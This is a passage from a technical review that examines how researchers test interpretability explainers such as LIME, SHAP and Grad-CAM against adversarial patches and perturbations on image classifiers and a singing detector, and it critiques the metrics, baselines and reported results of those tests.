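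Impact Coverage is the intersection over union of the patch and the region the explainer identifies as critical, averaged over the images. Besides LIME, the study included SHAP, Expected Gradients and GSInquire. SHAP estimates each part's Shapley value, which is its average effect over the possible orders of adding the parts. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many training images used as baselines. GSInquire identifies critical regions using information from inside the network. All values in the table are percentages, and a perfect match would score 100.

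| Patch scale | LIME | SHAP | Expected Gradients | GSInquire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 3.53 | 2.57 | 13.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.53 | 3.33 | 2.31 | 19.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.08 | 2.09 | 20.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 3.04 | 1.88 | 19.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 2.87 | 1.80 | 17.29 |

GSInquire scored nearly four times as high as its nearest competitor at the smallest scale and more than five times as high at the others. LIME, which won in the test by Göpfert and colleagues, came last. But GSInquire came from the group that designed this test. All six members of the team worked at the company DarwinAI, and two of them, Shafiee and Wong, co-wrote the paper that the study cites as the source of GSInquire. The numbers could still be right, but this is a reason to want an independent replication, particularly since the study doesn't give the settings for LIME, whose results depend on choices such as the number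 of altered copies.

Lin and colleagues also removed each critical region and measured how the network's output changed. Their Impact Score is the share of images for which the label changes or the network's confidence falls to half or less, and a stricter version counts only label changes. On the photographs without patches, the Impact Score was 38.05% for LIME, 44.15% for SHAP, 51.22% for Expected Gradients and 76.10% for GSInquire. On the stricter version, GSInquire's lead over Expected Gradients shrank to about three points (50.73% against 47.80%), so most of its advantage came from images where the network became less confident but kept the same label.

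With patches, GSInquire's Impact Score was between 64.50% and 68.90%, and LIME's was between 8.70% and 10.80%. However, the published results are inconsistent. Every image that passes the stricter version of the score also passes the ordinary one, so the stricter score can never be higher, but with patches it is higher in 19 of 20 cases and equal in the other. Somebody may have swapped the two column headings, which would not change the ranking of the explainers, but the inconsistency suggests that nobody checked the table very carefully.

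### How size limits the overlap

The scores in the Impact Coverage table are all low, and it's tempting to conclude that the explainers mostly missed the patch. Intersection over union doesn't allow that conclusion unless one also knows the sizes of the regions. Let the explanation cover a share $e$ of the image and the patch a share $a$. Even if the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one, the score can't exceed

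$$\frac{\min(e, a)}{\max(e, a)}$$

If an explanation covers 5% of the image and lies wholly inside a patch that covers 30%, the intersection is 5% and the union is 30%. The score is therefore 0.17, although every pixel of the explanation is in the right place. A random selection of as many pixels as the patch contains can score higher. If the patch covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the expected intersection is $a^2$ and the expected union is $2a - a^2$, so the score is about $a/(2-a)$, or 0.18 for this patch.

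| Patch covers | Explanation covering 5%, all inside the patch | Random pixels, as many as in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

For a patch covering 30% of the image, random pixels slightly outscore an explanation that makes no mistakes.

Lin and colleagues don't report the sizes of the critical regions, define the patch scale or include a random baseline. If the scale is the width of a square patch relative to the image, the largest patches cover 49% of the image. SHAP's score of 2.87% on these could then come from a region that covers 1.4% of the image and lies entirely inside the patch, which would be a very good result, or from a random scatter of 3% of the pixels. On the same assumption, GSInquire's 17.29% requires regions that cover at least 8.5% of the image on average, so its lead may come partly from marking larger regions.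 Larger regions would also help with the Impact Score, because removing more of an image is more likely to change the network's output.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, removed the size limit by comparing sets of equal size. If the patch has $k$ pixels, they take the $k$ pixels with the highest attribution and compute the intersection over union of those with the patch. A perfect score of 1 is therefore possible for every patch and every explainer that ranks pixels. However, if the network relies on only half of the patch, the rule still selects $k$ pixels, and the score falls if the remaining ones lie outside the patch. The same limitation applies to all explainers.

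They tested 14 explainers with ResNet-18 networks on three collections of photographs, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They used a signed-rank test to check whether each explainer did better than a baseline that gave every pixel a random value. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP significantly outperformed the other explainers on Impact Coverage in all three collections. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME that weights the altered copies so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values. The paper plots the sizes of the differences on a scale where the best explainer gets 1, so readers can't tell what share of a patch either explainer recovered.

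Impact Coverage was also at least as consistent as every other metric in the study. Gevaert and colleagues ranked the explainers separately for each image and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. Impact Coverage doesn't require the evaluator to decide how to replace hidden pixels, as most of the other metrics do. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, because a metric that gives higher scores for some feature of an explainer's maps that has nothing to do with the network will do so on every image, and its rankings will agree very well.

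### Do compact regions favour coarse maps?

Gevaert and colleagues suspect that granularity is such a feature. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and KernelSHAP assigns one value to each segment, so both produce maps made of large blocks. Such maps suit a patch, which is also one compact block. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which all use modified gradients, give neighbouring pixels very different values, and they did better on some other metrics.

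Hoedt and colleagues make the same complaint about the test by Göpfert and colleagues. They argue that pixel-wise attributions are often spread over the whole image but can still be densest around the region that matters. Measuring how much the strongest single pixels overlap with a compact region hides this concentration.

Averaging an explainer's map over segments can greatly raise its score, even if nothing else about the explainer changes. Suppose the attacked region covers 10% of the image. An explainer gives the region's pixels an average attribution of 1 and all other pixels an average of 0, with independent, normally distributed noise on each pixel that has a standard deviation of 3. The top 10% of pixels then include only about 16% of the region, and the intersection over union is 0.09, compared with 0.05 for random pixels. Averaging the same map over segments of 1,000 pixels each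 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.1. If the segments follow the border of the region, nearly every segment inside it then ranks above every segment outside, and the intersection over union is close to 1.

A person who looks at a heat map also averages over neighbouring pixels to some extent, so the averaged map is arguably what users get from the explainer anyway. Hoedt and colleagues similarly point out that gradient-based maps are described as highlighting regions even in publications on them. They therefore average the absolute attributions in each segment and rank the segments, which puts gradient maps in the same format as LIME's output.

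The complaint is correct as a criticism of the score, but it's less clear how much of LIME's lead it explains. Hoedt and colleagues spread the attack over the whole image and then added only the part of the perturbation that lay in the three segments an explainer ranked highest. On Inception v3, the network that Göpfert and colleagues used, perturbing LIME's segments changed the label of 40.86% of the images, compared with 26.52% to 28.14% for the gradient-based explainers without smoothing. So LIME kept a clear lead even though the attack wasn't compact and every explainer ranked the same kind of segment, superpixels that follow the colours in the image. The lead almost disappeared when the segments were equal rectangles instead, with 15.10% for LIME and 14.98% for Integrated Gradients.

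This points to another advantage LIME may have had in the original test. Göpfert and colleagues chose the regions to attack with an algorithm that groups pixels by colour, and LIME's superpixels also group pixels by appearance. They note that the two algorithms differ, which makes a perfect score almost impossible for LIME. Still, both tend to place borders where the colour changes, which doesn't help methods that select single pixels. One could measure this effect by repeating the test with gradient maps averaged over LIME's superpixels, and with attacked regions whose borders don't depend on the picture, such as squares at random positions.

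Hoedt and colleagues also ran a region test in which the altered regions exactly match the segments used by the explainers. They kept only the one, three or five segments where each perturbation was strongest, and continued with the cases in which this reduced perturbation still changed the label. For the singing detector, this left 52 excerpts with one altered segment, 146 with three and 215 with five. When only one of the 20 segments had changed, LIME identified it in fewer than half of the excerpts. With three or five altered segments, it rarely found them all.

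The results for photographs were similar. When one segment was altered, most explainers missed it more than half the time, though they did slightly better with superpixels than with rectangles. Hoedt and colleagues report no clear winner, noting mainly that LIME, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and plain gradients usually did slightly better than the versions with added smoothing. LIME's large lead doesn't reappear when all explainers rank the same segments, which fits the complaint about formats.

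They treat these results as evidence that explainers struggle, which is fair given how often explainers are advertised as faithful. But guessing would find the one altered segment out of 20 in only 5% of the excerpts, so "less than half" could still be far better than chance. When three of the 20 segments are altered, guessing would find all three about once in 1,140 attempts. An explainer can therefore miss at least one of the three on most inputs and still give a lot of information about where the attack was.

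A visible patch has sharp borders and unusual colours, so a segmentation algorithm that runs on the altered photograph may well trace it, and an edge detector will probably respond to it too. Some of the success in finding a patch could therefore come from the image processing instead of the explanation. Gevaert and colleagues mention an edge detector as a possible baseline but used random values. A stronger baseline for patches would be a map of visually conspicuous areas made without the network, like the control maps that Colin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues showed their participants. This objection applies much less to the faint perturbations that Göpfert and colleagues used.

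### Vision transformers and recent uses

All the region tests described so far used convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different squares. Grad-CAM assumes that the last layer preserves the layout of the image, which is less true once attention has mixed information from distant squares.

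*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that results don't carry over between architectures, although its benchmark doesn't use patches. It compared 13 explainers on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest in the pointing game with boxes on most networks, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. After switching from boxes to exact masks, Nishankar and colleagues concluded that much of this success came from saturation of the box-based metric rather than accurate localisation. Because the boxes and masks mark objects, the study can't show whether Grad-CAM would find a patch on a transformer. But its results make it risky to assume that the ranking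 by Gevaert and colleagues, which comes from ResNet-18, applies to newer networks.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored several explainers against adversarial patches, on transformers or other networks. There are only a few narrower uses. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) shows gradient and attention maps for attacked images, with a box around each patch, for the transformer DeiT and for ResNet. Readers can see whether a map highlights the area inside the box, but there is no overlap score.

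*IAP* (2025), which presents a method for making patches that people don't notice, measures how often the strongest point of a Grad-CAM map falls outside the patch. A point placed at random would miss a small patch nearly every time, so Grad-CAM could miss often and still do better than chance. The measurement also covers only one explainer.

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), which is mainly about patches built to escape highlighting, uses an older score that can be compared with chance. The score is the mask share, with the patch as the mask. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 8.2%, and a higher score means the map favours the patch. A map that highlights only a small part of a large patch can still score 100%. In most of the experiments, the patch sits in the top left corner, away from the main object, so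 a map can't score well just by marking the object.

Written words can also serve as the known region. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, may label a picture of a boar as a cauliflower if someone writes "cauliflower" on it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses such pictures to compare attention maps with attribution maps for individual parts, called heads, of a transformer version of CLIP. In two heads the attention maps were misleading, while the attribution maps marked the text. The attribution maps were still incomplete. One head's map covered the word "cauliflower" but missed the word "pot" on a picture of a melon, and another covered "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". With two pictures and no scores, this is an illustration and not yet a test. It would be easy to turn into one, because the evaluator knows exactly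 where the word is and can move it to see whether the marked area moves with it.

This kind of test can also be run without an adversarial attack, on detectors of AI-generated images. If an image generator repaints part of a real photograph and the detector then classifies the photograph as AI-generated, the repainted part is a natural reference for the explanation. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that scores maps against such local edits, but those maps come from systems trained to locate the edits, not from explanations of an existing classifier. It also warns that papers on detection usually print a few maps as illustrations, so readers can't tell whether a map is informative or just favours certain positions in every image.

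## Tests that spread the perturbation over the whole input

If an attack may change every pixel, no compact region exists that could favour coarse maps, but the evaluator also has no region to compare a map with. Praher and colleagues solved this problem by trying out parts of the perturbation to see which ones change the label, and Hoedt and colleagues later applied the same method to photographs. The test has five steps:

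1. Attack the whole input and keep the altered copy if the label changes.
2. Run the explainer on the altered copy to explain the new label, and note the $k$ segments it ranks highest.
3. Cut the perturbation into pieces along the borders of the explainer's segments.
4. Add only the pieces in those $k$ segments to the clean input.
5. Run the network on the result and check whether the label changes.

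Let $x$ be the clean input, $\delta$ the full perturbation, and $m_S$ a mask that is 1 inside the chosen segments and 0 elsewhere. The label-flip rate is the share of inputs for which

$$f(x + m_S\,\delta) \neq f(x)$$

If the top segments explain the new label, the perturbation in those segments should be enough to produce it. An advantage over occlusion and deletion is that the network classifies a clean input with a faint change instead of an image with grey holes.

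The singing detector has two labels, so any flip produces the label the attacker wanted. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand labels, and Hoedt and colleagues count a change to any of them, not just to the attacker's target. An explanation of the label "wolf spider" can therefore get credit for segments whose perturbation changes the prediction from "flower" to "bee".

Even a perfect explainer may not reach 100%. Suppose the margin for the new label starts at −0.6 and the perturbation in each of 20 segments raises it by 0.05. The full perturbation brings the margin to 0.4, but flipping the label takes at least 13 segments, so every explainer fails with $k = 3$. An evaluator could find out how often this happens by trying all 1,140 ways of choosing 3 segments out of 20, which takes fewer runs of the network than the 8,192 that each LIME explanation of a spectrogram required. Neither paper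 reports the highest flip rate an explainer could reach, or the flip rate for segments chosen at random.

Both papers use a magnitude baseline instead. It ranks the segments by the squared size of the perturbation in them, $\sum_{i \in S}\delta_i^2$, without running any explainer. If an explainer loses to this baseline, a better selection of segments existed, so the explainer's low flip rate isn't only due to the ceiling. The loss doesn't mean that a user would be better off with another method, because the baseline requires both the clean and the altered input, and people who use an explainer in practice don't have both.

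### Drawings and faint perturbations on spectrograms

Praher and colleagues began with visible changes. They took one excerpt without singing from each of 16 test songs and drew symbols on its spectrogram until the detector's output changed to "singing". In the examples they show, LIME's top three segments cover the drawings. They say they could have stopped there and trusted the explanations, as evaluators often do when a map looks reasonable.

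They then tested faint perturbations on a singing detector designed by Schlüter and Lehner. The detector labels excerpts of about 1.6 seconds and had an error rate of 11.54% on the test songs. From each song they drew ten excerpts whose label the attack had changed from "singing" to "no singing", and ten whose label had changed the other way. They did this separately for attacks on the sound wave and on the spectrogram. LIME ranked the 20 rectangles of each spectrogram, and three of them made up the explanation, the same number as in earlier work on singing detectors.

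The table shows the label-flip rates. For the last two columns, Praher and colleagues did not fix $k$. They added the perturbation in every segment that LIME gave a positive weight, and compared this with adding it in the same number of segments chosen by magnitude.

| Change of label | Attack on | LIME, top 3 | LIME, all positive | Same number by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No singing" to "singing" | sound wave | 53% | 86% | 99% |
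| | spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| "Singing" to "no singing" | sound wave | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| | spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Praher and colleagues also varied $k$ from 1 to 20. At almost every value the magnitude baseline flipped more labels than LIME, and LIME needed nearly all 20 segments to get close to 100%.

Each figure is based on about 160 excerpts, so its standard error is roughly four percentage points, or more if excerpts from the same song give similar results. The difference between 41% and 32% could be chance, but the difference between 53% and 21% is too large to be. LIME did worse when the new label was "no singing", as one would expect if that label is the detector's default. But the magnitude baseline also did worse with that label, so LIME can't be the whole reason.

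The baseline's success has a mathematical explanation, at least for attacks on the spectrogram. The Carlini & Wagner attack minimises $\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \alpha L$. If it reaches a minimum without running into the clipping bound, the derivative with respect to each $\delta_i$ is zero, which gives $\partial L/\partial \delta_i = -2\delta_i/\alpha$. To a first approximation, removing the perturbation from segment $S$ then raises the loss by

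$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i} = \frac{2}{\alpha}\sum_{i \in S}\delta_i^2$$

The right-hand side is the baseline's own score multiplied by a constant. This attack therefore makes the perturbation large where it strongly affects the loss, so the magnitude is highly informative about which segments matter. The attack may stop before it reaches a minimum, and for attacks on the sound wave the penalty applies to the wave instead of the spectrogram. Even so, the baseline is a much better guide to which segments matter under this attack than one would expect from Praher and colleagues' warning about magnitudes.

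A perturbation spread over the whole spectrogram may be too diffuse for LIME, but that can't be the only problem, because LIME also missed the altered segment in more than half of the excerpts where Praher and colleagues kept only the strongest piece of the perturbation.

Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME can't reliably find the relevant regions unless they are "rather obvious", which accurately describes their results. They also conclude that judging explanations by what looks reasonable leads people to accept explanations that don't reveal the real cause. In their drawing experiment, however, the explanations that looked reasonable were also correct. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that success with conspicuous changes is a poor predictor of success with faint ones. Evaluators who test explainers with visible patches or marks should be cautious for the same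 reason.

### LIME's fidelity score

LIME comes with its own quality measure, the fidelity score, which measures how well the linear model $g$ reproduces the network's outputs on the copies with hidden segments. It is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - \bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average output. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. The explanations of the drawings had fairly high scores, so a user might reasonably take a high score as a sign that an explanation is right.

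Praher and colleagues checked this on the excerpts with one altered segment by comparing the scores of explanations that ranked that segment first with the scores of those that didn't. The correct explanations scored only slightly higher on average, and the two ranges overlapped so much that a user couldn't tell from the score whether an explanation was correct.

The linear classifier with margin $3a + 2b - 4c$ shows why. If LIME hides inputs by setting them to zero, a linear model fits the outputs perfectly and the fidelity score is 1. Yet LIME ranks $a$ first, although the attacker changed only $b$. The score measures how well LIME describes the effect of hiding segments, which is not the same as the effect of the perturbation in them. The warning that fidelity scores can give a false sense of security is therefore correct, whether or not the flip test is sound.

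In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) report further problems with LIME's fit. For one photograph, the fidelity score was close to zero. Two runs with different random seeds also gave clearly different explanations, even with 16,384 copies. They attribute the instability to the weights that LIME gives the copies. In their formula, a copy with half of 20 segments hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so almost none of the copies affect the fit.

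This can't be what went wrong with the singing detector, because Praher and colleagues used a different formula, based on the cosine distance between the vectors of ones and zeros. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give the default version of this formula, in which a copy with a share $t$ of its segments hidden gets the weight

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

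Praher and colleagues chose a kernel width of $\nu = 0.25$, which gives a copy with half its segments hidden a weight of about 0.50. Nearly all the copies therefore contribute to the fit.

### Five image networks and thirteen explainers

For photographs, Hoedt and colleagues used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation. They also included three smoothed versions of every method except LIME: SmoothGrad with 25 noisy copies, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Their published code computes the flip rates on 10% of the validation images, or about 5,000 photographs per network.

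Hoedt and colleagues tried three ways of turning pixel scores into segment scores: averaging the raw attributions, their absolute values, or only the positive attributions. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one segment has pixels with attributions of 4, −4, 4 and −4, and another has four pixels with an attribution of 1 each. The second segment ranks higher by raw average (1 versus 0), but the first ranks higher by average absolute value (4 versus 1).

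They chose absolute values because these gave the highest flip rates in preliminary experiments. They therefore tuned the gradient-based explainers on the measure they later used to compare them with LIME, which gives those explainers a small advantage. Taking absolute values also discards the signs, so a segment that counts strongly against the new label can rank first.

The table shows the percentage of labels flipped with $k = 3$. The last column gives the best result among the nine smoothed versions.

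| Segments | Network | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Guided backprop. | Best smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | AlexNet | 68.54 | 52.16 | 57.78 | 60.18 | 54.84 |
| | VGG16 | 55.44 | 40.90 | 40.60 | 49.44 | 44.36 |
| | ResNet-50 | 44.70 | 27.18 | 27.10 | 36.20 | 35.54 |
| | DenseNet161 | 37.82 | 22.42 | 22.84 | 19.42 | 29.28 |
| | Inception v3 | 40.86 | 28.14 | 26.52 | 27.90 | 36.66 |
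| 16 rectangles | AlexNet | 41.14 | 38.90 | 41.52 | 43.80 | 35.56 |
| | VGG16 | 28.14 | 27.72 | 27.74 | 31.84 | 25.28 |
| | ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 15.56 | 15.36 | 17.60 | 17.78 |
| | DenseNet161 | 13.90 | 12.96 | 12.34 | 9.34 | 14.90 |
| | Inception v3 | 15.10 | 14.98 | 14.54 | 13.00 | 18.20 |

With superpixels, LIME flipped the most labels on every network. Guided backpropagation also beat plain gradients on every network except DenseNet161, the same order that Göpfert and colleagues found in their region test. With rectangles, LIME did not come first on any network, though on ResNet-50 it trailed the best smoothed version by only 0.26 points, well within the margin of error. Hoedt and colleagues' conclusion that LIME performs best on images therefore holds for superpixels but not in general.

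All explainers flipped more labels with superpixels than with rectangles, but this comparison is misleading because the superpixels added more of the perturbation to the input. Hoedt and colleagues set the segmentation algorithm to produce 16 superpixels and got about 11 on average, so three superpixels are about 27% of the segments, compared with 19% for three rectangles. When they repeated the test with equal percentages of segments, LIME still did better with superpixels. The gradient-based explainers did better with rectangles, so their apparent advantage with superpixels came entirely from the extra perturbation.

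Segment size may also explain part of LIME's lead. Superpixels vary in size, and hiding a large one removes more of the picture, so LIME will tend to give it a larger coefficient. A large segment also contains more of the perturbation and is more likely to flip the label. The gradient-based explainers' segment scores are averages over pixels, so they don't favour large segments. This would fit the finding that LIME's lead disappears when all segments are the same size, but the paper doesn't report how large the selected segments were.

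Garreau and Mardaoui's results suggest that the averaging makes a real difference. They show that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel equals the sum of each pixel's weight times its difference from the replacement colour. For smooth networks, the coefficient should therefore resemble the sum of the superpixel's Integrated Gradients attributions. On Inception v3, the five superpixels that LIME ranked highest and the five with the largest sums had an intersection over union of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. Hoedt and colleagues dropped the signs and divided by the segment's size, which moved their version of Integrated Gradients further from LIME than necessary. Also ranking the segments by the signed sum would show how much of the gap comes from the explainers and how much from the averaging.

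### Smoothing, simple networks and the baseline for images

With superpixels, smoothing raised the flip rates of Integrated Gradients and plain gradients by 4 to 10 points on ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3. On AlexNet it lowered both rates, and on VGG16 it raised the rate for plain gradients but barely changed it for Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation got worse with every kind of smoothing on all five networks. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that the standard explainers usually outperform their smoothed versions. With superpixels, they do so in 23 of 45 comparisons, and 15 of those 23 involve guided backpropagation. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends mainly on the explainer and the network.

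Choosing segments by plain gradients flipped only 14.54% of the labels on Inception v3, although it would give the best possible selection in a linear model. In such a model, the piece of the perturbation in segment $S$ raises the margin by $\epsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$, and for rectangles of equal size, the average absolute gradient ranks the segments by exactly this amount. Either no three rectangles would have been enough for most photographs, or the gradients at the altered image differ too much from those between the clean image and the altered one. The second possibility would also fit the benefit of smoothing on the deeper networks, since SmoothGrad averages the gradients over a wider neighbourhood.

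Hoedt and colleagues also report that explainers do better on simpler networks, with AlexNet first and VGG16 second. But their attack on AlexNet could change each pixel by up to 0.10, twice the limit for the other four networks. Part of a stronger perturbation is more likely to flip a label, whichever segments the explainer chooses. The limit was the same for VGG16 and the deeper networks, so attack strength can't explain why explainers did better on VGG16. Still, any three segments may be more likely to flip a label on VGG16. Without the flip rate for random segments, the results don't show that simpler networks are easier to explain.

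The magnitude baseline does much less well on photographs than on music. Hoedt and colleagues write in their discussion that all explainers surpass it on images, but in their detailed results the standard explainers were at least on par with it, and only LIME did better on DenseNet161.

Even these modest wins are weak evidence, because the attack used on the photographs has no penalty for the size of the perturbation and moves every pixel by the same amount in each round, regardless of its importance. The magnitudes therefore vary much less than with the Carlini & Wagner attack. Among equal rectangles, the baseline's choice is probably close to arbitrary, and among superpixels it mainly picks the largest.

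This also undermines the contrast that Hoedt and colleagues draw between music, where LIME fell below the baseline, and photographs, where it was clearly above it. The baseline was much lower for photographs. LIME's raw flip rates don't show that it works worse on music either. With 3 of 20 segments, it flipped 32% and 41% of the labels after attacks on spectrograms. With 3 of 16 rectangles, it flipped between 13.90% and 28.14% on every image network except AlexNet. These rates are also hard to compare, since one task has two classes and the other a thousand. Comparing several explainers is still good advice, but the differences between networks and segment types support it better than the difference between music and photographs.

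### Hiding a segment and adding its perturbation

The flip test and LIME measure different things. LIME starts from the altered input and hides segments, which removes both the perturbation and the original content underneath. The flip test starts from the clean input and adds pieces of the perturbation, while all the original content stays in place. Garreau and Mardaoui show what LIME's coefficient for segment $j$ approaches when there are many copies and all of them count equally:

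$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

Here $z_j = 1$ means segment $j$ is visible. Since each segment is visible in half the copies, this equals the average output with the segment visible minus the average output with it hidden.

An explainer can get this quantity exactly right and still fail the flip test. For example, an input might have four segments whose contributions add up to the margin for the new label. Each contribution has one part from the segment's original content, relative to the grey that replaces it, and one part from the perturbation.

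| Segment | Original content | Perturbation | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The clean input has a margin of −0.5. The full perturbation adds 1.4, which brings the margin to 0.9 and flips the label. LIME's coefficients are correct. Hiding A lowers the margin from 0.9 to −1.2, so the network depends on A for the new label. Hiding C raises the margin to 1.3.

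With $k = 2$, the flip test adds the perturbation in A and B. The margin rises only to −0.2 and the label stays the same, even though A and B are the only segments with positive coefficients. The perturbation in C alone would have flipped the label, because it raises the margin from −0.5 to 0.1. LIME does not select C because the original content there counts against the new label, and the attack only weakened that effect. The magnitude baseline avoids this problem because it depends only on the perturbation.

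This can also happen when the attacker alters just one segment. If only C changes, the margin is 0.1 and the label flips, but LIME still correctly ranks A first. Some of LIME's misses in the test with one altered segment may therefore accurately describe the effect of hiding a segment. Neither paper measures the effect of hiding the altered segment, so it is unclear how many do.

The example also suggests why LIME found the drawings. A thick line drawn over a quiet part of a spectrogram replaces much of the original content and adds a lot of evidence for singing. The line then contributes much more than the original content, so hiding the segment has nearly the same effect as erasing the line. A faint perturbation can easily contribute less than the original content.

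LIME can also fail to measure what it is designed to measure. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is one half for two superpixels and one sixteenth for five. If a perturbation works only when five pieces are all present, about one copy in 32 will contain all five, or 16 of the 512 copies that LIME used for each photograph. If it needs ten pieces, LIME will more often than not draw no copy that contains them all. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that LIME gives poor explanations when the outputs on the copies are badly unbalanced, and this would be an extreme case.

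Tan and colleagues add that LIME's copies lie far from the input, typically about 0.7 times the length of the image vector for ImageNet photographs. A faint adversarial perturbation moves the image only a short way, and its effect may disappear when half the picture turns grey. LIME would then describe how the network responds to damaged pictures and give little information about the attack.

A small change to LIME would separate these failures from the mismatch between the two questions. The evaluator could fill hidden segments with the same segments of the clean input instead of grey or the mean. LIME's random copies would then be clean inputs with parts of the perturbation added, which are the inputs the flip test uses. In the example with four segments, the coefficients become 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and the top two segments flip the label. Unlike in the region tests, the clean input doesn't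 reveal the answer, because the perturbation is in every segment. If LIME still selected the wrong segments, the cause would be its sampling or the linear fit.

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) uses a related idea. It fills segments with content from a contrasting image to estimate how much each segment contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

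Other tests with perturbations involve yet another question. *c-Eval* (2019) keeps the highlighted pixels fixed and searches for the smallest change to the remaining pixels that alters the prediction. The larger this change has to be, the better the explanation. In a linear model with margin $m$ and weights $w_i$, the smallest such change has length

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \notin E} w_i^2}}$$

where $E$ is the set of highlighted pixels. For a given number of pixels, the best explanation therefore contains those with the largest weights, regardless of how bright or dark they are. LIME would also take the pixel values into account, and the flip test depends on the particular perturbation. So even for a linear model, where nobody disputes how the output comes about, the three approaches can favour three different explanations.

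### How far the results count against explainers

The counterexamples found by Hoedt and colleagues show that the few segments an explainer ranks highest do not always contain what made the network output the new label instead of the original one. Hoedt and colleagues make the broader claim that their counterexamples disprove universal statements about explanation methods, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that LIME explains the predictions of any classifier faithfully. This goes too far, because an explanation can fail the flip test and still describe the effect of hiding segments perfectly.

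Someone who wants to know why a detector wrongly reported singing will probably assume that LIME's top three segments show where it went wrong. In Praher and colleagues' tests, the perturbation in those segments was enough to cause the error in about half of the excerpts at best. Ademi and Noppel (2026) still count LIME among the most widely used explainers, so many people could be misreading its explanations in this way.

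Hoedt and colleagues also write that three segments are usually not enough to explain a prediction. With the segments LIME chose, this was true for the singing detector in three of the four settings, and for every image network except AlexNet and VGG16 with superpixels. It remains open whether the best three segments would also be too few. For the singing detector, LIME's selection is part of the problem, since the magnitude baseline nearly always did better. For a photograph, finding out would require testing all 560 possible choices of three rectangles, only slightly more than the 512 runs LIME needs for one explanation.

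## What a pass or a failure shows about a method

Each score in a test with attacked inputs comes from testing one explainer on one network with one kind of attack. To recommend an explainer, an evaluator needs the result to hold for other attacks and, above all, for unattacked inputs.

### Patches that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, by Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, provides the clearest evidence that the attack matters. It compares ordinary adversarial patches with patches optimised both to change the label and to stay dark in Grad-CAM's map for the new label. The target label was random, except for the network called GAIN, where it was the least likely label. The score is the mask share. The patch covers 8.2% of the photograph, so an evenly bright map would score 8.2%.

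| Network | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on optimised patch | Target reached, ordinary | Target reached, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

The VGG19 results cover 50,000 ImageNet photographs. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps, but this training gave no protection.

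An evaluator who tested only the ordinary patches would conclude that Grad-CAM is good at finding the cause of a wrong label, while one who tested only the optimised patches would conclude that it does no better than an evenly bright map. Both results are correct. The ordinary patches were made without regard to the explainer, so the results on them estimate how well Grad-CAM does on patches of that kind. The optimised patches come from a search for failures, so they show that failures exist, but the figure of 6.80% does not estimate how often Grad-CAM goes wrong elsewhere. That figure matters most to people who expect an adversary, such as an insurer who receives manipulated medical images.

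Some failures appear without anyone searching for them. Subramanya and colleagues also made a patch for each of 20 target classes that works on many photographs. The ordinary patch for "bus" changed the label to "bus" in 92.6% of the test photographs, yet it received 0.0% of Grad-CAM's heat. The one for "potted plant" worked in 98.7% and received 1.1%. For most other classes, the patch received between 47.7% and 98.2% of the heat. Judged by the average of about 70%, Grad-CAM passes comfortably, but it missed the patch almost completely for two classes.

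### Why a patch is better evidence than a whole-image perturbation

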